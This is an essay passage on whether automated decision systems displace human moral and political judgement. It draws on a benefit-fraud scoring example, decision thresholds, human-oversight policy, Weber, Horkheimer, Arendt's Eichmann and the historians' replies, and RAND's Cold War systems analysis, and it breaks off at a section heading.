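# Whether automated decision systems displace human moral and political judgement

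## What it would mean for a system to displace judgement

An automated decision system is a procedure, run by a machine, that decides a case or determines most of the decision. A decision-support system only ranks, scores or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Governments use both kinds to help decide who receives welfare payments, which families a child-protection worker investigates and whether a defendant goes free before trial. Armies use them to pick targets and warn of missile attack. Since well before the computer, critics have argued that formal procedures like these push moral and political judgement out of public life. Defenders reply that calculation makes officials more accurate and consistent, and that much of what was called judgement was bias. The two sides often mean different things by "displace".

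In an invented example, a benefit office that pays housing support uses a program to score each claim between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that it is fraudulent. If the score passes a set threshold, the office stops the payment and sends the file to a caseworker. One claimant is a cleaner with two employers, an income that varies from month to month, and a brother who sleeps on her sofa. Her claim scores 0.6.

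Judgement can enter this decision at four points. Somebody chose the aim, which was to look for fraud rather than spend the same money finding people who qualify for support but never ask for it. Somebody wrote the rule, which sets what counts as fraud, what data go into the score and where the threshold sits. A person or a program then applies the rule to the cleaner's case. Finally, somebody reviews the result, hears her appeal and answers for any mistake. These points could be divided further. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the process leading to a lethal strike into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself, and concludes that no single person makes the moral decision. The same is true of the benefit office, so using a machine at one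 point does not settle what people do at the others.

### Two kinds of judgement

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant defined judgement in general as "the faculty of thinking the particular as contained under the Universal", where the universal is a rule, principle or law. He called judgement determinant when a person already has the rule and only needs to bring the case under it, and reflective when the person has only the case and must find the universal for it.

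The cleaner's file could require the caseworker either to apply a rule or to exercise judgement. Suppose the regulations cut the payment of anyone who shares a home with another earning adult. If the cleaner's brother has a job and has moved in for good, the caseworker applies the rule and closes the file. But suppose he arrived five weeks ago when his marriage ended, pays nothing and may leave tomorrow. Whoever drafted the regulation did not have his situation in mind. The caseworker now has to decide whether this is, for example, an undeclared household, a family emergency or a badly completed form, and what the office ought to do about it. "Judgement" here means deciding what matters in a case, and what to do about it, where no rule settles the answer. Disputes over automation are mostly about judgement in this sense.

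The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that Kant applied reflective judgement to classifying nature, finding things beautiful and ascribing purposes to living things. He did not offer the distinction as a theory of public administration, so applying it to officials is a borrowing. Hannah Arendt later made the best-known borrowing of this kind, for politics. The distinction is also less clear in practice, since an official needs some judgement just to see that "shares a home" might or might not cover a man on a sofa.

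The cleaner's case calls for both moral and political judgement. The moral question is what the office owes her, including whether it may stop her rent money on a suspicion before anyone has spoken to her. The political question is what the community should pursue together and who decides. That includes how much effort should go into catching cheats and how much into paying honest people on time, and whether parliament, a minister or a software contractor makes that choice. Good judgement on one question does not guarantee good judgement on the other. The office may treat this woman badly even after parliament has debated fraud policy thoroughly, and a conscientious caseworker may rescue every hard case under a policy that nobody voted for.

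### Rules, standards and the person in the loop

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the definition and the consequence in advance, for example that a claim ends if savings exceed 10,000. A standard names a consideration, such as "reasonable need", and gives the official discretion in weighing it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes the conflict this creates for judges, police officers, teachers and social workers, who apply general policy to particular people. They must treat everyone alike, which takes rules, and also respond to each person's circumstances, which takes discretion. Increasing one reduces the other, and no objective formula determines the balance.

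The argument against discretion is that it subjects claimants to the private morality of an unelected official, which may be biased or capricious. The argument for it is that policies have vague and conflicting goals, which someone has to reconcile when deciding a household's case, and that households keep presenting circumstances no drafter foresaw.

A threshold on a score is much closer to a rule than to case-by-case discretion. The same inputs always produce the same result, and a detail such as a brother's divorce counts only if somebody made it an input. An office that adopts a threshold therefore gives up discretion in individual cases, at least until a caseworker opens the file. Whether that is a loss depends on how officials had been using their discretion.

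Whether the program displaces judgement also depends on the role the office gives a person. With a human *in* the loop, the program proposes a decision, and nothing happens to the cleaner's money until a caseworker approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the program stops the payment itself, and the caseworker may step in to restore it. With people *out* of the loop, the program acts and nobody can intervene, though the cleaner may still be able to appeal afterwards.

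Legislators have put a lot of weight on these arrangements. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. The first approach has an obvious hole, which Green points out: on the letter of such laws, any nominal human involvement is enough, so a caseworker who clicks "confirm" on every flag takes the office outside the restriction. The UK's data-protection regulator has said that rubber-stamping does not count. But none of the seven documents that ask for meaningful input defines it precisely. Green draws three conditions out of them: the person must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the system works, and must weigh all the relevant information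 instead of leaning on the score. (Debates over weapons have run into the same trouble with "meaningful human control".)

### The moral choice inside a number

Decision theory has a standard answer for where to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is true, C_false the cost of a false accusation, and C_miss the cost of a missed fraud.

- If the office stops the payment, it wrongs an honest claimant with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false.
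- If the office pays, it misses a fraud with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_miss.
- Stopping costs less when (1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss.
- Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss).

The office should therefore act when

**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general version, which also allows for costs and benefits of correct decisions. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows that those extra terms drop out if each of the two costs measures how much worse the mistake is than the correct decision.

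| C_false : C_miss | Threshold | Claim scoring 0.6 | Claim scoring 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 0.8 | pay | pay |
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | stop | pay |
| 1 : 4 | 0.2 | stop | stop |

The cleaner's estimated probability of fraud, p, is 0.6 in every row, and nothing else about her changes. An office that thinks a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed fraud pays her rent, while an office that thinks they are equally bad does not. More data about claimants would improve the estimate of p but would not show which row is right, because the rows differ only in how they weigh the two harms. Ling and Sheng write that the costs may come from experts or from some other method, and that work in the field usually takes them as given.

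In the bottom row, the office stops claims that are probably honest. The algebra is correct, and Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. But stopping a rent payment may be more serious than refusing a card, which is mostly an annoyance.

Somebody also has to decide whose costs to include. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary, but his example of a bank deciding on loans includes the effects on the bank's assets and leaves out those on the applicant. If the benefit office did its accounts the same way, it would count a false accusation as one letter and perhaps an hour of a caseworker's time, and leave out the cleaner's eviction. Using a single threshold for everybody also assumes that a wrongful stop does equal harm to every claimant, whether or not they have savings to live on. Costs can vary with the case,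 and in Elkan's card example they grow with the size of the transaction, but someone has to ask for this.

The ratio can also get into the system without anyone choosing it. Ling and Sheng observe that ordinary classifiers use a default threshold of 0.5, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. They also mention that when nobody knows how bad each mistake is, a common fallback is to set the ratio from how rare each class is. If one claim in fifty is fraudulent, this treats a missed fraud as 49 times as bad as a false accusation and puts the threshold at 0.02, so the office flags anyone more suspicious than the average claimant. Changing the training data can have the same effect as changing the threshold. In theory, a developer who discards three quarters of the honest claims before training and leaves the threshold at 0.5 gets the same decisions as one who openly sets it at 0.2. Elkan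 doubts that this kind of rebalancing works well with standard learning methods, and recommends calculating the decision explicitly from the probabilities.

The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. If only 30% of claims that score 0.6 turn out to be fraudulent, the office is not acting on the ratio it chose.

The threshold also doesn't fix how many mistakes of each kind the office will make. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better "that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer", and many people read this as an instruction to convict only above 10/11, or about 91 per cent certainty. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, rejects the belief that such a threshold will produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. Two imaginary offices, each with 1,000 claims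 and a threshold of 0.8, show why. In the first, 100 claims have a 0.9 probability of fraud and the other 900 have 0.1, so the office wrongly stops about 10 honest claimants and misses about 90 frauds. In the second, 100 claims have a probability of 0.85 and the rest 0.01, so the office wrongly stops about 15 honest claimants and misses only about 9 frauds. Both offices weigh the two harms in the same way, but their balance of errors is very different. A minister who promises the public a certain balance therefore also needs to know how the scores are distributed.

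A deeper objection is that the whole exercise assumes the two harms can be traded at some rate. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends the method even for legal verdicts, arguing that judges should minimise expected "justice costs" and deriving from this how confident a judge must be to find someone guilty. But someone who thinks the state may never cut off an innocent claimant merely to save money will reject any ratio, whether 4:1 or 400:1, because they think it is morally wrong to use a ratio at all.

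### Four different claims

With this much in place, "the system displaced judgement" splits into four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most drastic form of displacement is elimination, in which nobody at any stage considers the moral or political question that the decision raises. The absence of a caseworker is not enough to establish this. An investigator would have to examine the aim, rule, case and review stages and find the question missing from all of them. The threshold would still be the supplier's default, the contract, minutes and test reports would not mention wrongful stops, and the appeal body would check only that the program ran correctly. A single memo in which an official weighed the harm to honest claimants would disprove elimination. Even where elimination has occurred, it is hard to prove, because people may consider a question without recording it.

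Relocation means that the question is still answered, but by other people, at another time or in another form. Van Diggelen and colleagues give a guided torpedo as a clear example, because humans make the moral decision when they launch it and the torpedo only carries that decision out. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain acoustic signature is a less clear case, as is an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They place these cases on a spectrum with no definite boundary. Deciding early gives people more time to deliberate, but they know less about the situation in which the decision will take effect.

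To show that judgement had been relocated in the benefit office, one would want to know who set the threshold, when and why, what they knew about claimants, and who used to decide instead. If the people who set it considered only how many files the investigators could get through in a month, they answered a staffing question, and the moral ratio was a by-product.

Showing concealment requires proof that somebody made a judgement and that the office presented the result as the output of a neutral procedure. Suppose a manager lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 in March to meet a savings target, and in April the cleaner gets a letter about irregularities that "the system" has found. The manager's email and the letter would together prove both. Judgement on a question cannot be both concealed and eliminated, because concealment requires that someone judged. Concealment often accompanies relocation,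 but relocation can be open, as it would be if a parliament printed the threshold in the statute.

Judgement is weakened when a person still has the task of judging but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to do it well. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving people moral tasks under conditions that make the tasks impossible, because those people then take the blame for a faulty design. How often caseworkers agree with the program is weak evidence of weakening, since a caseworker who confirms 98 per cent of flags may be approving them without scrutiny, or may have a very good program. A better test is to mix wrong flags in with the real ones, and compare how many of them caseworkers catch with how well they do on the same files without a score. Evidence from the field is mixed. Green cites a London study in which police judged a live facial recognition system's matches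 to be correct at three times the true rate, but also an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

All four claims also require a comparison with how decisions were made before the system was introduced. Offices used checklists long before they used software. If caseworkers got through forty files an hour with a checklist and never asked about claimants' personal circumstances, then the program displaced a checklist. If a caseworker used his discretion to punish claimants he disliked, the program displaced that discretion too, and few people would want it back.

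## Bureaucracy, instrumental reason and the case of Eichmann

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other organisations "exactly as does the machine with the non-mechanical modes of production". He meant this largely as praise. Salaried officials who work from files under a clear chain of command are quicker and more precise than the landowners and other prominent locals who used to run counties and courts as a sideline. They also decide "without regard for persons". Weber thought a bureaucracy came closer to perfection the more its officials excluded from their work love, hatred and everything else that cannot be calculated.

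### Calculation and what it is for

Stephen Kalberg's *Max Weber's Types of Rationality* identifies four senses in which Weber used "rational". The contrast between formal and substantive rationality matters most here. Weber defines both for economic life in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), the posthumous English translation of part of an unfinished treatise. Formal rationality is the extent to which people can and do express an activity in numbers. Substantive rationality is the degree to which the activity adequately supplies a group of people with goods, measured against a set of ultimate values. Weber allows any values, including social equality, a hierarchy of classes and the power of a state at war.

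A bakery with immaculate accounts is formally rational even if half the town cannot afford its bread. Its substantive rationality depends on what one thinks the bakery is for, so nobody can judge it from the accounts. Talcott Parsons, in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, explains why Weber expected formal and substantive rationality to conflict. Firms produce for people who can pay, whether or not others need the goods more. Exact accounting also works best under free competition and strict workplace discipline, which may go against people's moral standards. An organisation therefore cannot always introduce more calculation without changing anything else.

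In law and administration, formal rationality means deciding by general rules. The official considers only those features of a case that the rule names and that can be stated unambiguously. In the earlier example of the benefit office, the official considers the cleaner's income and the number of adults in her home but not her brother's divorce. Such an office could treat every claim alike, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still leave people without the rent money it exists to provide.

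Weber is often remembered for picturing the judge as an automaton that takes in case papers and court fees and returns a verdict with reasons attached, though he did not quite endorse this picture. He reported that people angrily reject it, and suggested that this was because a thoroughly bureaucratic justice would come fairly close to it. He also noted that legislators sometimes instruct judges to treat cases individually, and that administrators claim a good deal of creative freedom. But he denied that this freedom resembles a prince's favour, because in principle an official can always give reasons that others can debate, either by bringing the case under a norm or by weighing ends and means. Weighing ends and means leaves room for judgement even in Weber's ideal office.

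Weber defended rules by comparing them with what they replaced. Under older forms of rule, sacred tradition settled some matters and a lord's whim settled the rest, so a petitioner's success could depend on being liked. Weber used the label "Kadi-justice" for decisions that a judge takes case by case from ethical or practical values. The name comes from the judge in Muslim courts and is unfair to their long tradition of legal scholarship. People who want equality before the law and protection against arbitrary power need rules and officials who apply them dispassionately. So do merchants, who have to predict what a court will do.

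Weber also saw that formal equality does little for people without property, who want courts and offices to make up for their position in life. Officials could do this only by deciding informally and on ethical grounds, which the rules are meant to prevent.

### The official and the politician

In a lecture to students in Munich in 1919, Weber distinguished the duties of officials from those of political leaders. He held that an official's honour lies in carrying out an order conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". If the official thinks the order is wrong he should object, but if his superiors insist he should carry it out anyway. A political leader, by contrast, must take personal responsibility for what he does and never pass it to anyone else. Weber thought that without the officials' self-denial the whole apparatus would collapse.

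This is already a claim that judgement moves elsewhere. When a clerk applies a rule he dislikes, the moral and political question remains, but a minister has answered it and must defend the answer in public. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) describes the model's purpose as keeping administration out of democratic politics, and adds that the model was later reduced to a stereotype and a scapegoat for everything people disliked about bureaucracy.

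The arrangement works only if someone at the top does judge, and Weber gave several reasons to doubt that anyone does. The minister is an amateur facing experts, who keep far more of their knowledge secret than they need to. When Frederick the Great issued decrees abolishing serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. Weber complained that in the Kaiser's Germany career officials had moved into the leading political posts and still behaved like officials, so the people making political decisions had been trained not to answer for them. This relocates judgement to the wrong place, and it comes close to concealing it, since an official who sets policy can present it as mere administration.

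Weber also worried about the people who work in bureaucracies. In a 1909 speech, which appears in *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, he said that "each man becomes a little cog in the machine" and that the man's one preoccupation is whether he can become a bigger cog.

### Mannheim's organisers

Karl Mannheim, a sociologist who lost his chair in Frankfurt when the Nazis came to power, developed this worry into a theory about who still gets to think. He lectured in London on *Rational and Irrational Elements in Contemporary Society* (1934) and reused the title for a part of *Man and Society in an Age of Reconstruction* (1940), the enlarged English version of his 1935 German book.

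Mannheim distinguishes functional from substantial rationality. A series of actions is functionally rational if it is organised so that each action has a role in reaching a goal set in advance. Substantial rationality is a person's ability to act intelligently in a situation from their own insight into how events are related. A private soldier can carry out his part of a functionally rational operation perfectly without knowing what the operation is for.

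Mannheim claims that organising work more rationally does not make people better at thinking for themselves, and tends to make them worse at it. An organisation splits a task into parts so that nobody who does one part needs to understand the whole. People who spend their working lives this way get used to having others think for them. A few organisers think through the long chains of actions, and they become more powerful in society as a result. When the economy collapses or war threatens, everyone else feels helpless and looks for a leader, as Mannheim had recently seen Germans do.

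Mannheim's account combines relocation with weakening, because the organisers gain the judgement that everyone else loses. But it is doubtful that people who have no occasion to judge at work lose the capacity to judge at all. A railway clerk with no say over the timetable may still be a thoughtful voter or a good chairman of his union branch. Mannheim assumed that habits of dependence carry over, but he was interpreting recent history and had no measurements of anybody's judgement before and after. Comparison with the past is also difficult, because a farmer in 1800 understood his farm but not necessarily the distant wars and grain markets that could ruin him. Insight may have fallen behind the demands of an interdependent society more than it has declined.

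The organisers may also judge badly. Someone can understand how each action leads to the next without ever asking whether the final result is worth pursuing.

### Horkheimer on reason and ends

Max Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School of critical theory, argued in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) that modern people no longer have a rational way to ask whether an end is worth pursuing. He contrasts two ideas of reason. Subjective reason is the ability to calculate probabilities and so match means to a given end. Objective reason, which he finds in Plato, Aristotle and German idealism, is an order in the world itself, against which people can also judge the ends. Objective reason always included calculation, but only as one part of a larger whole.

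He argues, roughly, that thinkers used reason to dissolve superstition and eventually turned the same criticism on the idea of an objective order, which came to look like one more myth. Calling something reasonable could then only mean that it was useful for something else. In his view, this means two aims can be compared only as means to a third. Ultimate aims become matters of taste, and "justice is better than oppression" has no more rational standing than "red is more beautiful than blue". People still believe in justice, but there is "no rational agency authorized to appraise" it.

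The political consequence, according to Horkheimer, is that if a powerful economic group finds that dictatorship suits its interests and has a real chance of success, nobody can raise an objection founded on reason. The most anyone can say is that the plan might backfire. In an earlier essay, *End of Reason*, he describes reason as the "optimum adaptation of means to ends" and says that it is as indispensable to modern warfare as to business.

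Horkheimer's criticism also applies to Weber. Weber's substantive rationality is still calculation, in the service of ultimate values that are taken as given. Horkheimer complains that it therefore offers no way to judge between one end and another.

But none of this shows that judgement about ends has vanished. On Horkheimer's own account, people still choose the ends, though reason has left the choice to society's conflicting interests. He even concedes that "reason has never really directed social reality", so rational judgement did not govern before the change he describes either. People have lost the standing to say in public that an aim is wrong, as opposed to inefficient or unpopular, and to have this count as knowledge. If an official says in a meeting that a policy is unjust, the others stay politely silent, though they would answer an objection that it will cost four million. This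 loss might well weaken judgement, since a person can have time and information and still lack authority, but it falls far short of eliminating it.

Horkheimer comes closest to describing the elimination of judgement in a passage on mechanised thought. Once a word or idea becomes a tool, he says, people can use it without repeating the reasoning behind it, much as a mathematician uses symbols. But someone did that reasoning once, so with a formula the judgement has been moved to an earlier time. Problems start when nobody checks whether the formula still fits.

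One can also reject the choice he offers. People who do not believe in a rational order of the universe still argue about ends all the time, by pointing out that two aims conflict or that a policy treats others in a way its supporters would not accept for themselves. Jürgen Habermas later built a theory on this sort of argument. Horkheimer did not want to abandon reason either. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), which he wrote with Adorno, traces tendencies that turn cultural progress into its opposite, and many readers have taken it as a farewell to the Enlightenment. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends the contrary reading, quoting Horkheimer and Adorno's stated aim of preparing a positive conception of enlightenment.

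### Administrative murder

Weber observed that anyone who gains control of a bureaucracy can use it. An occupying army, for example, need only replace the top officials, and the rest will keep working. If any case shows officials carrying out an aim they never judged, it ought to be the murder of Europe's Jews.

Adolf Eichmann ran the section of the SS security apparatus that organised the deportation of Jews to ghettos and killing sites. Israeli agents seized him in Argentina in 1960, and a court in Jerusalem tried him the following year. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Germany, reported on the trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). She expected a monster and found a man who talked in stock phrases and said that officialese was his only language. She concluded that "sheer thoughtlessness" had made him a great criminal, meaning that he could not look at anything from another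 person's point of view, not that he was stupid.

Eichmann told the court that he had felt free of guilt after the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where senior officials discussed the "final solution". The most important men in the state had approved it, and he felt it was not his place to judge. This uses Weber's division of labour as an excuse. Eichmann also claimed to have lived by Kant's moral philosophy, and gave the judges a passable definition of the categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that could be laws for everyone. Arendt thought he had replaced the moral law with Hitler's will. She objected that Kant's ethics depends on each person's faculty of judgement and so rules out blind obedience. Her later theory of judgement grew partly out of the trial.

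Arendt rejected Eichmann's excuse that he was a cog. She agreed that bureaucracies tend to turn people into cogs, but argued that a court tries a person and that, in politics, obedience and support are the same. She supported his sentence of death by hanging, which was carried out.

Zygmunt Bauman shifted the argument from the individual to the organisation. *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) contends that modern bureaucracy was a necessary but not sufficient condition of the genocide, which was not a relapse into barbarism. In Bauman's account, a long chain of tasks separates each official from the deaths. Each official sees only his own task and asks whether he has done it well, so technical responsibility replaces moral responsibility, and the victims become figures on a form. Raul Hilberg, whose history of the genocide Bauman drew on heavily, found an example in the railway accounts.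 The German railways charged third-class passenger rates for deportees, with half fare for children under ten, no charge for those under four, and a group discount for large transports. Some critics of autonomous weapons have since compared them with this kind of systematic killing.

### The historians' replies

Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) most seriously undermines Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. Stangneth worked through Eichmann's writings in Argentina and the transcripts of long conversations he held there in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Arendt had seen only fragments of this material. Among friends, Eichmann said that he had been an idealist who thought along with his orders rather than merely taking them, and that his one regret was not having killed all the Jews on the regime's lists, more than ten million people. Stangneth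 concludes that Eichmann pretended to be a dim functionary at his 1961 trial to save his life.

Arendt's defenders can answer that a fanatic may be thoughtless in her sense. Eichmann had a whole worldview and still never considered the deportations from the point of view of the people on the trains. This answer is partly fair, but it makes thoughtlessness very hard to disprove, since no amount of reflection by Eichmann would count against it. Defenders who give it also abandon the inference that made the case seem relevant to bureaucracy in general, that an ordinary official acted as he did because his office had relieved him of the need to judge.

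Arendt's book contains evidence against that inference. She describes the emigration office that Eichmann ran in Vienna in 1938, where Jews went from counter to counter, losing their property and rights, and left with a passport. Jewish leaders who visited from Berlin compared the office to an automatic factory. Eichmann was organising a system very like Weber's automaton.

Ian Kershaw, Hitler's biographer, shows that this kind of initiative was common. His essay *Working Towards the Führer* (1993) takes its title from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an official in the Prussian agriculture ministry, who said that Hitler could hardly order everything he wanted and that everyone had a duty to anticipate him. Ministries, party offices and regional bosses competed to do so, and the more radical proposals tended to win. Kershaw explains this with Weber's concept of charismatic authority, which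 rests on devotion to an extraordinary leader and which Weber contrasted with rule-bound authority. An official working towards Hitler had a general direction but no rule that settled what to do next, so he had to use judgement.

Other historians have attacked Bauman's emphasis on the distance that bureaucracy puts between killers and their victims. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a battalion of German reserve policemen who shot about 1,500 Jews at close range in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Their commander first offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at that point.

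Paul du Gay, in *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000), goes further and blames the Nazis for destroying the kind of office that Weber described. In April 1933 they passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, and afterwards they expected officials to serve the Nazi movement. An official who treats everyone alike is an obstacle to such a regime. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks bureaucracy naturally produces genocide, but it is only a partial defence of Weber, because rules can themselves discriminate by race. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 did, and a scrupulously impartial clerk could apply them while following procedure.

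Together, the replies show that bureaucracy did not eliminate judgement. The leaders considered whether to murder the Jews and decided to do it. Eichmann approved, and many people below them used what discretion they had to make things worse. Judgement was no safeguard, and in Kershaw's account more people were killed because officials had room to use theirs.

Bauman's point about the rest of the apparatus holds up better. A state that deports millions needs many people to schedule trains and check invoices, and most of them need not share Eichmann's convictions. Others had made the decision, and official terms such as "evacuation" and "special treatment" helped to conceal what it was. It is much harder to establish how many of these people actually gave it no thought, because after the war a railway official had much the same reason as Eichmann to say that he had only been doing his job.

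## Systems analysis from the first bomber studies to Vietnam, 1946–1972

While Horkheimer was criticising the reduction of reason to matching means to ends, mathematicians and engineers in California were trying to do this as rigorously as possible for the US Air Force. They worked for Project RAND, which began inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) traces their ambition to Warren Weaver, who had run a wartime panel of mathematicians and hoped for a mathematical science of warfare. By early 1947 the method was known as systems analysis.

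Operations researchers in the Second World War had mostly answered narrow questions about existing equipment, such as whether night patrol bombers should be black or white, and combat soon showed whether their answers were right. RAND's analysts advised the Air Force on weapons it would have to keep for ten or fifteen years, and they had no war in which to test their advice.

A systems analysis has five parts. Suppose an air force has $1 billion to spend and wants to be able to destroy an enemy's arms factories.

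1. The **objective** is what it wants to achieve, here factories destroyed.
2. The **alternatives** are the ways of achieving it, here a fleet of 200 light bombers or a fleet of 100 heavy ones, which cost the same.
3. The **costs** are whatever the air force gives up. They include the money and perhaps the crews.
4. The **model** is the set of equations that predicts what each fleet would do.
5. The **criterion** is the test that turns those predictions into a ranking.

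| Invented figures | Light fleet | Heavy fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Factories destroyed for $1 billion | 60 | 50 |
| Crews lost | 120 | 40 |
| Factories destroyed per crew lost | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The light fleet is better on damage per dollar, and the heavy fleet is better on damage per crew lost. An analyst can combine the two criteria by counting each crew lost as equivalent to v factories left standing. The light fleet is then worth 60 − 120v and the heavy fleet 50 − 40v, which are equal when v is 1/8. An air force that buys the light fleet therefore treats a crew as worth less than an eighth of a factory, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. As with the benefit office's threshold, the air force could not determine what v should be by improving its predictions.

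### The bomber study of 1950

RAND's first large test of systems analysis was a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union, finished in March 1950. Edwin Paxson, who had done operations research for the Eighth Air Force in England, led the study. He assumed a fixed budget for buying and running a bomber force for four years and a fixed amount of fissile material, and asked which combination of bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in a single opening strike. His team compared more than 400,000 combinations using hundreds of equations. They also simulated duels between bombers and fighters, in which an interceptor in a good position shot down its target 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent in the Second World War.

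Watts lists three criteria in the finished study: damage for a fixed cost, without regard to losses; damage per pound of aircraft lost; and damage per aircrew lost. Under the first two, the best aircraft was a cheap turboprop weighing about 107,000 pounds at take-off. Under the third, it was a bomber of about 170,000 pounds.

Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, reports that the main calculation gave aircrews' lives zero weight because RAND saw no way to quantify them. The resulting plan was to fill the sky with cheap, vulnerable aircraft, many of them decoys carrying no bomb. This infuriated the many Air Force commanders who were former pilots.

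Banzhaf thinks that leaving out crews' lives pushed the study towards propellers and away from the jets the Air Force wanted. But on Watts's account, Paxson recommended turboprops under all three criteria, so counting crews seems to have changed the size of the aircraft but not the type of engine. Other choices mattered at least as much. The study assumed only one strike, so a bomber that came home was no more useful than one that crashed after dropping its bomb. Staff at the Air University, the Air Force's college for officers, objected that several strikes would probably favour jets, and so would a larger budget. Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist, pointed to the fixed supply of fissile material. More could be bought within a few years, but the study held the supply fixed, and money that could not be spent on bombs went to decoys.

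The Air Force rejected the recommendation. Watts thinks the Air Force was right, and cites the B-52 jet bomber, which entered service in 1955 and is still flying. His argument relies partly on hindsight. Paxson's team was working to the budget of a president who wanted to hold down military spending, and the Korean War, which began three months after the study appeared, more than tripled that budget. The Air Force was not a neutral judge either, since it had ordered 87 B-47 jets in 1948.

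Someone at RAND did consider the moral question, having calculated the results per aircrew lost. But a reader who saw only the main calculation would not have known that it rested on a view about the worth of a crew. The Air Force's leaders noticed because the lives were those of men like themselves. The people in the target cities had no such readers, and their deaths were either part of what Paxson was trying to maximise or left out of the calculation.

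The Air Force rejected the study's conclusion but adopted systems analysis. It was competing with the Navy for money and the atomic mission, and Watts notes that many airmen valued the method's apparent scientific rigour in that contest. An organisation that wants numbers to support its case has a reason not to dwell on the judgements used to produce them.

### The criterion problem

RAND's economists used the failure to argue that choosing a criterion was harder than doing the calculations. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Charles Hitch, who ran the economics division, calls "the criterion problem" the central problem of operations research. In January 1951 he, Hirshleifer and four colleagues wrote an internal paper on how to tell which weapon system is best. They argued that a correct answer would require a function giving the value to society of every outcome, which nobody had or knew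 how to derive. A nation's political aims in war are not usually numerical, so in choosing the objective "there can be no escape from the need for judgment".

Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, devoted a chapter to the problem of choosing a criterion. They wrote that the best system is in principle the one whose gains most exceed its costs, but that there is no accepted way to subtract "dollars spent or aircraft lost from enemy targets destroyed". There may also be several gains and costs with no common measure. They concluded that no criterion suits every purpose, and they listed common mistakes, including neglecting a decision's side effects and relying on a ratio that hides the absolute size of the gain or cost.

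Roland McKean later illustrated how choosing a weapon by a ratio can mislead. In his example, one bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion, and another destroys 200 for $50 billion. The first destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the second destroys 4, so an analyst who maximises the ratio buys the first, which might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". The absolute numbers do not settle the choice either, because somebody still has to decide how many targets are enough.

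The economists disagreed about how to account for lives. Hirshleifer wrote in 1950 that if a man costs $10,000 to replace but the Air Force would sacrifice $15,000 of equipment to save him, the analyst should use the larger figure, "cold-blooded as it may sound". Hitch and McKean thought no single price would do. They preferred that the analyst discard every option that is worse than another in both dollars and lives, then show the decision-maker the remaining trade-offs. In the invented example, neither fleet would be discarded, and a general would have to choose between ten more factories and eighty crews.

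This keeps the moral choice with someone who has the authority to make it. But the 1951 paper pointed out that any choice the general makes implies an exchange rate between lives and dollars, and suggested that analysts learn that rate early and build it into their designs. The general's judgement in one case would then become a rule for later ones.

Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, tried to recover such rates from past decisions in a 1963 dissertation supervised by the economist Thomas Schelling. The Air Force had expected to spend $80 million designing an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber. Allowing for overruns and running costs, and assuming that the capsule would save between one and three lives a year, Carlson put the minimum value the Air Force placed on a life at between $1.17 million and $9 million. Five years later Schelling argued that public spending on safety should reflect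 the valuation of "the people who may die". He proposed measuring what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. Banzhaf shows that the figure governments now use to value lifesaving regulations grew out of this work. The calculation stayed much the same, but the authority to set the price passed from commanders to those at risk, a political change that no one could have derived by optimisation.

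RAND also produced an analysis that holds up well. In 1951 the Air Force asked where to put its overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter nearly turned the job down because it seemed tedious, then realised that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy such bases in a surprise attack. He and three co-authors came to judge each plan largely by how many bombers would survive to retaliate. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases only for refuelling on the ground. The Air Force agreed, and saved about a billion dollars in construction. Watts observes that the 1954 report used no enormous computer model. The team did well because they changed their criterion when they understood the problem better.

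### Wiener and Samuel

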